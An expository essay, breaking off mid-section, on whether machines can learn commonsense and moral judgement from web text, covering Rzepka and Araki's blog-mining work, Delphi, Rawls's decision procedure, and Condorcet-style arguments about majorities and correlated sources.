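# Web text as a source of common sense and emotional knowledge for machine moral judgement

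## What it means to learn morality from web text

Machine ethics is the part of computer science that tries to build programs that can tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, Rzepka and Araki (2005) proposed that a machine could learn the difference by searching web pages for what people usually do, what tends to happen as a result and how people feel about the outcome. They worked at Hokkaido University in Japan and had household robots in mind.

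Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is cleaning a flat when somebody calls out "Baby is sleeping!" A person would hear this as a request to stop the noise, even though it contains no command. Rzepka and Araki (2014), in *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*, want the robot to reach the same conclusion by search, without a programmed rule about babies. The robot looks up what usually happens when a robot of its kind cleans, and finds that cleaning makes noise. It then looks up what noise does to a sleeping baby, and finds that the baby wakes and the parent is unhappy. The sentence leaves open whether the noise comes from the cleaner or the baby, so the robot also has to work out that the cleaner is the source before it stops.

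Before sketching this future machine, the same laboratory had tried a simpler one. In *Just Keep Tweeting, Dear*, Takagi, Rzepka and Araki (2011) let ten people tell a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, whether it had picked a good or bad moment to clean. The robot could use this feedback to learn when and where to keep away. But people gave less feedback than the researchers had hoped, because they were busy and preferred to rely on the robot's common sense, which it did not have.

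### Rules that need common sense

The older approach to making a robot safe is to give it rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics begin by forbidding a robot to harm a human being. Rzepka and Araki found the laws logical enough, but saw that a kitchen robot would struggle with the verb "harm". They needed a way to calculate what harms whom, in which situation, and why the robot should do anything about it. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who causes pain by snapping a dislocated shoulder back into place, which no sensible rule against harm should forbid. A robot may also take ordinary speech too literally. In *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, Rzepka and Araki (2015) imagine one robot that steals a coffee when it hears "grab me a cup of coffee", and another that calls the emergency services because its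 owner plans to "kill some time" at the weekend.

Machine ethicists call a method top-down if it applies principles stated in advance, as a robot with Asimov's laws would. A bottom-up method learns from many examples. In 2006 work that Rzepka and Araki discuss, Marcello Guarini trained a simple neural network on sentences about killing and allowing to die, each marked acceptable or unacceptable, without supplying a moral theory. Both methods take a good deal of labour. Even hybrids of the two typically need extensive manual work to encode the rules or examples, according to *Principles2Plan* (2025), a paper on ethical planning for robots.

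The Hokkaido proposal is bottom-up, and it is attractive because the examples already exist. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) records a standing complaint about bottom-up systems, which also applies here, that they offer no transparent justification for their verdicts and produce ethically shallow results. Rzepka and Araki reply that a system that stores its knowledge in plain language can more easily explain its decisions, because anyone can read the sentences it relied on. This reply is only partial, because those sentences show where a verdict came from but do not give the reader a reason to accept it.

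### Writing common sense down by hand

Common sense here means everyday knowledge that most people in a culture share and seldom state, for example that noise wakes babies. It can differ between cultures. Rzepka and Araki report that washing one's face after watching television is obvious behaviour among Chinese people and possibly very rare among Japanese people.

Since the 1980s, researchers had been trying to give machines such knowledge by typing it in. The most determined attempt is Cyc, which Doug Lenat, its founder, describes in a paper with Marcus. Cyc's staff read random pieces of text and looked for what the writer had taken for granted. If a horse enters a barn "while its head was still wet", the reader knows the head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns do not. A staff member would generalise the point as far as it held (animals have heads), write it in a logical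 notation and check it by hand before entering it. Producing tens of millions of assertions took four decades and 2,000 person-years, and larger teams generally got less done.

Rules of this kind can cover feelings too. Lenat and Marcus show how a program can argue that a parent who sees a daughter take her first step is smiling. The program needs six premises, including that people love their children and that a significant accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy. This is emotional knowledge, which covers how people typically feel about an event when they act in it, are affected by it or watch it. Every premise holds only by default, so the argument is strong but not conclusive.

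Open Mind Common Sense, which ran from 1999 to 2016, collected statements such as "Birds often make nests out of grass" from members of the public, who volunteered to type them in. The English collection passed a million entries. ConceptNet began as a version of this collection that a computer could process more easily. It is a network of words and phrases joined by labelled links. For example, the link (dog, HasA, tail) records that a dog has a tail. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a release with over 21 million links.

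That figure overstates ConceptNet's usefulness, because 18.1 million of the links came from Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, and a robot learns little about conduct from a list of synonyms. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, examined the 3.4 million English entries of a later release and found that 90% of them concerned word relations or classification, such as a mango being a fruit. Crowd workers accepted 88.6% of a sample from the remaining, common-sense portion as always or sometimes true, but that portion was thin. When Rzepka and Araki looked up restaurants in 2015, they found 90 entries in the English ConceptNet, the largest, and none in the Japanese. Ninety entries is not many for a robot that has to know, for example, that customers wait for a waiter in some restaurants but not in a McDonald's.

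Hwang and colleagues filled part of the gap with ATOMIC 2020, a database of 1.33 million entries, much of it written by paid crowd workers. About 149,000 entries record reactions, such as "if X votes for Y, then Y feels grateful". But they think hand-built collections will never cover every situation a language-using program may encounter, so they use theirs mainly to train a language model, a program that learns patterns in text by being trained to predict it. A model trained on text that often includes "fire is hot" will tend to supply "hot" after "fire is".

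### Web authors as unwitting contributors

Where volunteers cannot write down enough common sense for a machine, existing web pages may supply it. Vanderwende (2005), in *Volunteers Created the Web*, proposed treating people who write web pages as unintentional contributors of common sense. Rzepka, Ge and Araki (2006), in *Common Sense from the Web?*, described this as a reversal of roles. People normally use the internet to gain knowledge, and here a machine would use it to learn about people's common behaviour and feelings.

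Vanderwende argued that a program can find common sense in text even if people seldom state it, because writers reveal it when they mark exceptions. "A bat is the only mammal that can truly fly" implies that most mammals do not fly. Someone who describes a nasty burn that "luckily didn't leave a scar" implies that burns often do. Her program searched for grammatical patterns that carry such assumptions and rewrote the assumptions as plain statements.

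Extracting facts or patterns automatically in this way is called text mining, and the body of text searched is called a corpus. In 2015, Rzepka and Araki used a 5.5-billion-word corpus of Japanese blogs. Some text mining needs hardly any grammar. To find out why people clean, Takagi and colleagues searched the web for the Japanese equivalent of "I cleaned because", with a gap for the reason, and picked out the words most characteristic of the results. Dirt, dust and garbage ranked near the top.

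Counting can also indicate which facts matter most. Vanderwende divided the number of pages that contain both of two words by the number that contain the first. In January 2005 Google found 12.5 million pages with "bird". Of these, 13.9% also contained "fly", 2.9% "swim" and 0.2% "molt", which is roughly the order of importance a person would choose. The same calculation exposed an odd entry in Open Mind Common Sense, where a volunteer had written that the purpose of rope is "to hang people". Of the pages that mentioned rope, 15% contained "hold" and 8% contained "hang", though the count does not distinguish hanging people from hanging laundry.

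She had little evidence that the extracted statements were good. One judge rated 300 of them, all from two dictionaries, as the program had not yet crawled the web. They scored 4.83 out of 5 for truth and 2.4 for generality, while the volunteers' statements had scored 4.28 and 3.26 in an earlier evaluation. Dictionaries are written to be true, so the high truth score is weak evidence that statements extracted from web pages would be true.

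The miner needs a lexicon, a list of words sorted into categories, to gather emotional knowledge. Rzepka and Araki took theirs from Akira Nakamura, who spent decades collecting expressions of emotion from Japanese literature and sorted them under ten headings, including joy, anger, fear and shame. They added a second lexicon for social consequences, with headings such as praise and punishment. A program can then find an act in the corpus and count which of these words appear near it. The results depend on context. The 2005 paper reports that most Japanese people like beer, especially cold, but that a search for "warm beer" brings up mostly dislike.

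Web text is also useful for a household robot because it covers household matters extensively. Rzepka and Araki found about 40.9 times as much text on what to do when you cut your finger as on what to do when you rule the world. *Replacing Sensors with Text Occurrences for Commonsense Knowledge Acquisition* (Rzepka, Krawczyk and Araki, 2015) extends the idea to the physical world. A robot could learn from text that fire is hot without touching it, and if it found no mention of hot floors, it might treat a hot floor as a sign of danger.

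### What people write, what they believe and what is right

The vacuum cleaner can learn from its search that noise upsets people, but it needs something more to reach the moral judgement that it should stop. For Rzepka and Araki, that is what most people would do or approve of. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) defines commonsense morality as the body of moral standards that most people intuitively accept, a notion it traces to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. In the paper's example, taking a penny lying in the street is usually acceptable, but taking cash from a wallet lying there is not. Commonsense morality in this sense describes what a group of people accepts, and the group may be mistaken.

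They also recall David Hume's distinction between what is and what should be, and remark that nobody could assume in advance that a program trained to predict text would learn much about what should be. This distinction and one more are needed to separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that the web shows what people write, that it shows what they believe, and that it shows what is right.

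Web text shows what people who write online say, which may not be what they believe. Rzepka and Araki admit that a program must avoid concluding from Harry Potter that people can fly on broomsticks. But they argue that invented stories still contain real human feelings, so a reader's pity for a dragon is evidence of what readers care about. That seems fair for feelings, but the program must still distinguish sentences that report feelings from those that describe invented events. Some people also hold beliefs they do not write down. Rzepka and Araki observe that Japanese bloggers are usually anonymous and seem to speak openly, but they hesitate to say that the bloggers' average opinion represents the whole society.

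Researchers can test the step from writing to belief by comparing the system's output with the moral ratings of a panel of people and counting the agreements. The result holds for people like those on the panel. It cannot settle whether the shared judgement is right, because the panel's ratings are also beliefs. Rzepka and Araki touch on this problem when they mention the height of Mount Everest, which satellites have re-measured and most people get wrong. They regard such common errors as harmless because they make no difference to everyday life. A common moral error could matter a great deal to the people it affects, and no independent measurement exists to correct it. The proposal therefore needs a separate argument that following the majority is a reasonable way to act.

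The methods have changed a good deal since 2005. The first systems counted words, in search results and later in blogs, and judged an act by the good and bad outcomes that people described alongside it. From about 2020, researchers instead trained language models on collected verdicts. Hendrycks and colleagues assembled more than 130,000 examples, some of them from the web forum Reddit. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced *Delphi*, a model trained on about 1.7 million judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) later presented it in a journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. A third approach draws moral judgements from models that have learned from text alone. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) use base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow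 instructions or behave well. Their method searches for the set of verdicts that fit together best according to the model's own predictions, and uses people's verdicts only to score the result.

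## The argument for imitating the majority, and what it assumes

Rzepka and Araki came to ethics while building a program that could hold a conversation in Japanese. To avoid writing its personality by hand, they tried to compute the average personality of Japanese internet users. If most users wore jeans and T-shirts, "Mr. Internet" would wear them too. This proved much harder than they had expected, but they kept the idea of "average thinking" because they thought it could serve as a safety valve for a robot that has to make decisions while its owner is out.

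### Ethics without a textbook

Their argument starts from an analogy with language. People learn to speak without studying grammar, and most people behave ethically without studying ethics. A robot might therefore learn to act as most people in its culture act, without working through philosophers' generalisations. By 2014 Rzepka and Araki had found support in the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that moral judgements come from quick, unconscious reactions and that people think of the reasons afterwards. If Haidt is right, people's verdicts may be sound even where their explanations are poor, and it makes sense for a program to collect the verdicts.

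They also distrusted the usual alternative, a robot with built-in rules, because it obeys whoever wrote them. In 2005 they asked whether machines would be safer "imitating millions not few". Ten years later, Rzepka and Araki added that a method based on crowds spares designers from committing to one ethical theory and from the endless job of writing a rule for every possible situation.

The researchers thought that the web's uneven coverage, with far more text about cut fingers than about ruling the world, could itself protect people. A program could set a threshold and ignore any possible action that people mention too rarely. Similarly, if a search for a combination of words found nothing, the program would treat that combination as abnormal.

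The analogy with grammar gives some reason to think that a learner can pick up moral behaviour from examples, but no reason to think that the examples are good ones. Usage settles what is correct in language, so a word acquires a new sense if most English speakers start to use it that way. Cheating on taxes, however, does not become right even if most people in a town start to do it.

Imitating the majority still leaves a few people in charge, because somebody has to choose the corpus, the lexicon and the threshold, and each choice can change the verdict. A threshold that excludes rare acts can also exclude good ones, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. The number of pages about an act depends on how much people like writing about it as well as how often they do it. Still, a vacuum cleaner seldom needs to do anything unusual, and excluding acts such as world domination does not make it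 less useful.

Rzepka and Araki recognised that imitating the majority might go wrong in a crisis. They planned to simulate a robot alone in a flat with an intruder, and wondered whether it would react as most people do, by getting scared and doing nothing. Would such a robot be useful just because it had not assaulted the burglar? If it did hurt the burglar, could the burglar sue the owner or the programmer, when most of society had decided what the robot should do? Their earlier experiments suggested that the robot would call the emergency services, which is presumably what most people think one ought to do, whatever they would do themselves. A designer has to decide whether the robot should copy what most people do or what they approve of, since the two can differ.

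### Doubts about the majority

In 2005 Rzepka and Araki admitted that the hypothesis "the majority is always correct" was perhaps not perfect, but said they would keep it for as long as it worked. By 2014 they had narrowed it to the assumption that most people express ethically correct opinions about the behaviour of *others*. This restriction is sensible, since people often excuse in themselves what they condemn in others. Their program also followed the majority only if more than two-thirds of the people it found agreed, and otherwise avoided the action.

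Even so, they asked in the same paper, "Are most of us really correct?" They cited James Surowiecki, who argued for group judgement in *The Wisdom of Crowds* but also noted that groups can do worse than individuals when a charismatic person influences them directly. They worried about conspiracy theories and pointed out that some groups saw Osama bin Laden as a hero. They also noted that many people would lie about what they think of a friend's new partner, which leaves open whether a machine that imitates these people by lying can count as safe.

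As a remedy, they planned in 2014 to have the program check the crowd's knowledge against highly cited research papers and results from other languages. In 2015 they added legal documents and called these checks a "doubt mechanism", to be built when language technology had improved.

These checks would catch different errors. Research papers can correct a false belief about consequences, such as the belief that a folk remedy helps a feverish baby, but they cannot settle how much a parent should sacrifice for the baby. Legal documents contain standards of conduct, but legislators often share the public's prejudices, and the law has at times permitted grave wrongs. Blogs in other languages look more promising, because one culture's mistakes may not be another's. If two cultures disagree, though, the disagreement does not show which of them is mistaken. Rzepka and Araki could not say whether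 combining cultures would lead to a universal morality.

They still ended the 2014 paper confidently. They wrote that a machine with access to millions of people's experiences could become a better judge than a person, and that the experiences of crowds would be enough for household robots, phones and cars. Cars are an odd item on that list, because a car that misjudges a situation can kill somebody, whereas a phone may embarrass its owner.

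### Rawls's decision procedure

Jiang and colleagues gave a more philosophical version of the argument when they presented Delphi, their model trained on people's moral judgements. They traced their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who had asked in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) whether there is a reasonable way to decide between people's competing interests. Rawls compared this task to inductive logic. People judge every day whether evidence supports a conclusion, and logicians try to state the principles behind those judgements. He proposed treating moral judgements the same way.

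Rawls began by defining a competent judge as someone who has normal intelligence and knows what usually follows from common actions. Such a person looks for reasons on both sides, tries to allow for his or her own prejudices, and can imagine each of the interests in a dispute as if it were his or her own. Rawls did not define competence by the principles a judge accepts, because the judges would then simply have confirmed the principles he had used to select them.

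Rawls then kept only those of their judgements that met certain conditions. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, must have looked into the facts, must have given everyone concerned a chance to state their side, and must feel certain. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical cases. Other competent judges, at other times and places, must have decided similar cases in the same way. If a third of them went one way, a third went the other way and the rest could not decide, he discarded the judgement. The judge must also not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because the verdicts are meant to test such principles.

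The next step, which Rawls called explication, is to look for a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. Finding such principles is one reason to accept them, partly because individual quirks tend to cancel out across many judges and cases. Rawls also wanted the principles to win acceptance from competent judges after open discussion, to help settle disputes that are still open, and to be able to override some of the judgements they came from. For example, people often blame others for traits they could not have avoided even if they had wanted to. When shown that this conflicts with a principle they accept, many decide that the principle is right and the blame was a mistake.

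Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a way to carry out Rawls's proposal on a large scale, using crowdsourcing and neural networks. They give two reasons for working from examples. The first is that machines have trouble applying abstract rules that conflict, such as "it is wrong to lie" and "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" when the truth would hurt them. The second is that using many other people's views reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, though they concede that some of their choices inevitably involved values. This second reason is close to the Hokkaido researchers' preference for the views of millions of people over those of a few.

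But Delphi carries out only part of what Rawls had in mind. It learned from people's verdicts on short descriptions of situations, such as ignoring a phone call from a friend, and those people had no facts to investigate and nobody to hear out. Bloggers come closer to Rawls because they often write about real events, but the events are frequently their own, so they have an interest in the outcome. Delphi also yields no principles. Rawls required principles in ordinary language that an average competent person could understand, but any regularities Delphi has found are in the 11 billion parameters of a neural network, where nobody can compare them with a doubtful verdict and decide which to revise.

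In 1971 Rawls described ethical theory as work "from both ends", in which people sometimes change a principle to fit their judgements and sometimes give up a common judgement because it conflicts with justice. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues treat it as an amendment that Rawls made because a crowd can share a prejudice, but his 1951 work already includes the idea that a principle may overrule a judgement. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi does not fully work from both ends. They also built an experimental version that compares Delphi's verdicts with ten general moral rules, including one against killing, to find the judgement that leaves the fewest contradictions.

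Rawls supports starting from what people think, but he selects their judgments carefully and allows principles to correct them. His procedure therefore lends little support to a program that counts whatever opinions it finds and follows the majority.

### From "most people think so" to "it is right"

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) use Hume's distinction between what is and what should be to object to systems of this kind. They call a system *mimetic* if it gets its values by imitating people. It may draw on people's preferences, their survey answers, large datasets on their behaviour or what they write about values, so text mining qualifies. An *anchored* system ties its behaviour to something worth having for its own sake, such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person,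 while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from well-known exceptions such as misleading a murderer.

Their example of the mistake is an argument with one premise, "Few people tell the truth", and the conclusion "Therefore, not telling the truth is ethical." The premise does not support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. They argue that a conclusion about what anyone ought to do needs at least one premise about what is right or good, because premises that only describe the world cannot justify it.

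A defender of imitation can supply the missing premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues agree that this closes the logical gap, but they object to the premise for two reasons. First, most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. Second, people do not want the values they observe in one another, since they know they will observe bad behaviour as well as good. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson later asked, in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), what facts could justify the conclusion that machines should imitate our behaviour perfectly.

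This is a strong argument against a robot that copies what people do. It is a weaker one against a robot that follows what people say about other people's conduct, which is what Rzepka and Araki assumed in 2014, because people who cheat may still condemn cheating. But those opinions are also subject to what Kim and colleagues describe as outcome bias, in which people judge the same behaviour more harshly if they dislike how it turned out. A program that counts good and bad outcomes near a phrase could easily pick up this bias. If two people drive home drunk, and one arrives safely while the other hits a cyclist, the stories that follow will describe the same decision in very different words.

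The best reply to the charge of confusing facts with norms is that moral judgements are fallible evidence about what is right and wrong. The philosopher W. D. Ross, whom Kim and colleagues quote, thought that the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. Sense-perceptions can mislead, as when a stick looks bent in water, but scientists still rely on them. On this view the missing premise is more modest: if most people who have thought about an act and have nothing to gain from it judge it wrong, it is probably wrong. This gives the argument the premise about right and wrong that it logically needs, and makes its conclusion only probable and open to correction.

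Kim and colleagues doubt even experts' moral judgements. Their 2021 paper reviews studies in which professional ethicists were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as other people. They argue that designers therefore need independent principles to assess the judgements a system learns from, and that taking those principles from the same system would be circular.

They show what such a principle might look like using the example of a shop that leaves watches on open display. Somebody wants a watch, can get away with taking one, and treats these as sufficient reasons for stealing it. If everyone with the same reasons did the same, the shop would install security and nobody would get away with it. The thief cannot consistently believe that the reasons would still hold if everybody acted on them, so the plan fails the test. Popular opinion has a part in this test because whether the shop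 would react that way is a question of fact, and a poll could give a first approximation of the answer. In their approach, a machine can use what it learns from observing people to apply a principle, but not to derive one.

By that standard, the Hokkaido proposal is less purely imitative than it looks. Rzepka and Araki based it on the hypothesis, similar to Bentham's view, that people do everything in order to feel good, and in 2015 they gave their imagined agent a single rule: "always try to increase user's well-being but never violate common sense". Well-being is an anchor in Kim and colleagues' sense. When the vacuum cleaner searches the web to find out whether noise upsets a sleeping baby, it collects a fact and then applies a value its designers chose. The objection does apply to the second half of the rule, which forbids the agent to violate common sense even when common sense is wrong.

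The majority has often been badly wrong. Many societies accepted slavery for centuries. Kim and colleagues mention the Pennsylvania constitutional convention of 1837–38, whose delegates voted by 77 to 45, a 63% majority, to deny Black men the right to vote. A program that required a two-thirds majority would have given no verdict. A program with a 60% threshold, which Rzepka and Araki tried in 2015 and found slightly more accurate, would have endorsed the vote. The answer to a moral question should not depend on such a setting. Counting consequences would have done no better. In the United States before the Civil War, people who helped slaves to escape risked fines and prison, so a program that searched for punishments mentioned near an act would have found plenty of evidence that helping was wrong.

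Following the majority can also be defended as democratic, whether or not the majority is right. *What would the average human do?*, a 2017 article in the magazine The Outline, describes a program that learned from some 18 million votes on whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Ariel Procaccia, one of its developers, granted that people sometimes make decisions one disagrees with, but thought that "overall democracy works". When the choice was between killing a homeless person and killing somebody with a home, the program selected the homeless person. The law professor James Grimmelmann objected that crowdsourcing makes a machine "ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people are".

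Democracy is a good reason to accept the result of an election in which everyone affected could vote, after a public argument and under a constitution that protects minorities. People who complain about their neighbours on a blog have not voted, so the case for following them has to be that large numbers of people tend to get things right. The same article quotes a team at Duke University making a claim of this kind, that combining people's moral views "may result in a morally better system than that of any individual human".

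### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the classic mathematical argument for this idea in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Suppose also that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

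We can see why with three voters. If each is right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is right with probability 0.648, which is higher than any single voter's 0.6. The gain becomes much larger with more voters, but only if each voter is right more than half the time.

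| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.51 | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The bottom row of the table shows the Pennsylvania problem. If a shared prejudice makes each person slightly more likely to be wrong than right, asking more people makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. We can't tell from the votes which row applies, because a large majority looks the same in either case.

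The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that philosophers dispute whether moral questions have one, but that the theorem does not need grand, universal moral facts. A standard that a society has already constructed is enough, provided that the vote does not create it. The question of whether noise wakes babies clearly has an answer that does not depend on a vote. But whether it is rude to vacuum at nine in the evening may depend only on what the neighbours think, in which case the majority cannot be mistaken and the theorem is unnecessary. The hard cases are those, like slavery, in which most people now believe that a whole society was wrong.

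The size of the majority matters as well as the size of the group. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority leading by d votes is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where each voter is right with probability p and wrong with probability q. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 94% of the time on average, but when they split 8–6, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time.

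This is a problem for Rzepka and Araki's two-thirds rule, which depends on the share of people who agree and not on the size of the lead. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a 3 to 1 result has a 69% chance of being correct and a 30 to 10 result has a chance above 99.9%, though three-quarters agree in both. A program should therefore assign much lower confidence to a verdict based on four sentences about an act than to one based on forty.

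A thousand independent writers who are each right 60% of the time would split roughly 600 to 400, so they would almost never reach the rule's two-thirds threshold. If a search does find a majority that large among them, either the question is easy or something has pushed the writers in the same direction.

### Writers who share their sources

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence of voters "notoriously violated". Voters can fail to be independent even if they don't copy one another. Two bloggers who have never met may have read the same news story and grown up with the same sayings, and if the story is misleading, it will mislead both of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about secret ballots, which prevent voters from influencing each other but do not remove the influences they share.

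The theorem's independence condition is more plausible if it requires only that voters be independent given the influences they share. But some shared influences are misleading, and on the questions they affect, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the competence condition. Dietrich and Spiekermann instead assume only that voters are competent more often than they are incompetent. They can then prove that large groups do better than small ones, but not that a group of any size is infallible.

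Suppose that on 80% of questions the common influences are helpful, and each writer is right with probability 0.7. On the other 20% they are misleading, and each writer is right with probability 0.3. A single writer is then right 62% of the time. The majority of a very large crowd is right on nearly all of the first group of questions and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it is right about 80% of the time. That is better than a single writer, but adding more writers will not improve it further.

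A simple formula shows how quickly shared influences use up the advantage of numbers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. To find that number in the simplest case, take n sources whose errors all have the same variance, a measure of how widely they scatter, and let r be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The variance of their average is then 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. The n sources are therefore as informative as

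n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones.

For 1,000 writers and a correlation of 0.05, the denominator is 50.95 and the answer is just under 20. A million writers would also give about 20, because the formula can never exceed 1/r. The value of 0.05 is an illustrative assumption, and quite a small one.

This rule describes the variance of an average and does not determine how often a majority is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, uses a bell curve to estimate the majority's accuracy from the effective number of voters. With 20 effective voters who are each right 60% of the time, the estimate is about 82%, whereas a majority of 1,000 independent voters would almost certainly be right. The approximation is rough. In the example of helpful and misleading questions, where the correlation is about 0.11, it gives 77%, while the true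 limit is 80%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula, which he credits to the statistician Leslie Kish, to nine language models from seven families. He asked them whether one sentence followed from another, which is not a moral question, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

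This makes Rzepka and Araki's doubt check look more valuable, because it is the part of their plan that addresses the theorem's weakest condition, though they postponed it. If the same influences lie behind all the Japanese blogs, another 10,000 would add very little to the first 1,000, while a hundred blogs in Portuguese might add more because their authors watched different television. The check would not help with a prejudice common to both countries.

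### A brake on strange actions

This leaves a narrower claim than the one Rzepka and Araki began with. Common opinion is poor grounds for concluding that an act is right, but it can give a machine a reason to stop. Suppose a robot has decided on some other basis, such as an order from its owner, to vacuum the inside of the fish tank. It searches for people who have done this and finds either nothing or accounts from people who regretted it. To treat that result as a reason to stop, the robot need only assume that if an action in the home is both harmful and odd, people will seldom describe it, or will describe it with dismay. This is a weaker assumption than that the majority is a reliable judge of ethics.

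Used in this way, common opinion can only rule out actions, not authorise them. The two-thirds rule then makes good sense, because the robot does nothing and asks when opinion is divided. It also matters less if the writers' opinions are not independent. If a thousand writers provide only as much evidence as twenty independent ones, that is too little to settle a moral controversy, but probably enough to establish that vacuum cleaners should not be used on fish. The 2005 paper's phrase "safety valve" describes this role better than its references to learning ethics.

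A brake of this sort works well when stopping does little harm and there is somebody to ask. A vacuum cleaner that stops without good reason leaves some dust on the floor. But a robot alone with a small child and a fire cannot wait for a consensus, so its designers would have to decide in advance what it should do in an emergency.

The brake also favours whatever is customary. In 1850 it would have held a machine back from helping a runaway slave, since the law punished people who helped and many writers condemned them. It would not have stopped a machine from catching the runaway on its owner's orders, because slave-catching was legal and familiar. To refuse that order, the machine would have needed a principle that the majority around it did not accept.

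## Early systems that judged acts by what bloggers wrote about them

Before a machine can use common opinion, even as a brake, a program has to turn what people write into a verdict. In 2005 Rzepka and Araki proposed doing this for likes and dislikes with a score they called Positiveness. The program counts how often people write that they dislike, hate, like or love something, and multiplies the counts for the two stronger words by 1.3. The printed formula is

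Positiveness = (disliked + 1.3 × hated) / (liked + 1.3 × loved)

If a search for "beer" finds 40 mentions of disliking it, 10 of hating it, 200 of liking it and 50 of loving it, the formula's numerator is 53 and its denominator is 265, so beer scores 0.2. Another 200 mentions of liking beer would lower the score to 0.11. A score that falls as liking rises contradicts the name "Positiveness" and the rest of the paper, in which the robot should try to remedy low Positiveness. The numerator and denominator were probably swapped in print. Swapping them back gives beer a score of 5.

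The weight of 1.3 can never change a score by more than a factor of 1.3. Beer still scores 5 without it, because the strong words make up a fifth of the mentions on each side. A more serious weakness is that the ratio, like the two-thirds rule, ignores the amount of evidence, so something that five people like and one dislikes also scores 5.

Liking something is different from approving of it, and depends on the circumstances. Rzepka and Araki gave the example of sweets, which please most people but can be a nightmare for the mother of a small child with new teeth. Running away is neutral in itself but bad as part of a robbery. They therefore wanted the program to look up an act's usual consequences and score those.

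### Searching for consequences

Rzepka, Masui and Araki (2009), in *The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances*, designed a moral judgement program for a toy robot that would listen to children and give them advice. The program takes an actor, an action and an object, searches the web for the three together and examines the phrases that follow. It counts expressions of permission and prohibition, such as the Japanese for "should" and "not allowed", and words for emotions.

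The program classified the actor by counting phrases on the web. It classed X as a human being if "X has lied" appeared more than 20 times, as an animal if "to keep X" did, and otherwise as a thing. This method correctly classified 90% of animals but only 60% of humans. The researchers gave no accuracy figure for the moral judgements. They hoped to refine these judgements with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's scheme for measuring pleasure and pain.

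A year later, Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2010) presented a working version in *Machine Moral Development*. They adapted a program that Shi and colleagues had written in 2008 to find the emotions people associate with a phrase. The paper's examples include the Japanese phrase *okane wo nusumu* ("stealing money").

1. The program attaches five endings to the verb, which mean roughly "because", "since", "if", "when" and "and then". Each result reads like the first half of a sentence about what came of stealing money.
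2. It sends the five phrases to the search engine Yahoo Japan and collects up to 500 snippets, or short extracts, for each.
3. It searches the snippets for words from two lexicons, one of emotions and one of social consequences.
4. It counts the matches in each category and ranks the categories.

For stealing money, the system found only nine emotion words, of which three expressed anger, two sadness and one fear. (One step of the printed example swaps the counts for anger and sadness.) The leading social consequences were punishment and scolding.

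The program used a version of Nakamura's emotion lexicon with 2,100 expressions, including proverbs and idioms such as one for a heart that dances with joy. It had 1,175 expressions for anger, gloom, fear, shame and dislike, more than twice the 527 for joy, fondness and relief. The program therefore had more ways to detect bad feelings than good ones, although a few common words may have produced most of the matches.

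The researchers compiled the second lexicon themselves, taking the idea from the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. In his theory, children first judge an act by whether it brings punishment and then by what they gain from it. Later they care about other people's approval and the law, and may eventually reason from a social contract or universal principles. The lexicon has five pairs of categories: praise and reprimands, awards and penalties, social approval and disapproval, legal and illegal, and forgivable and unforgivable. It began with 134 expressions, most from Japanese thesauri.

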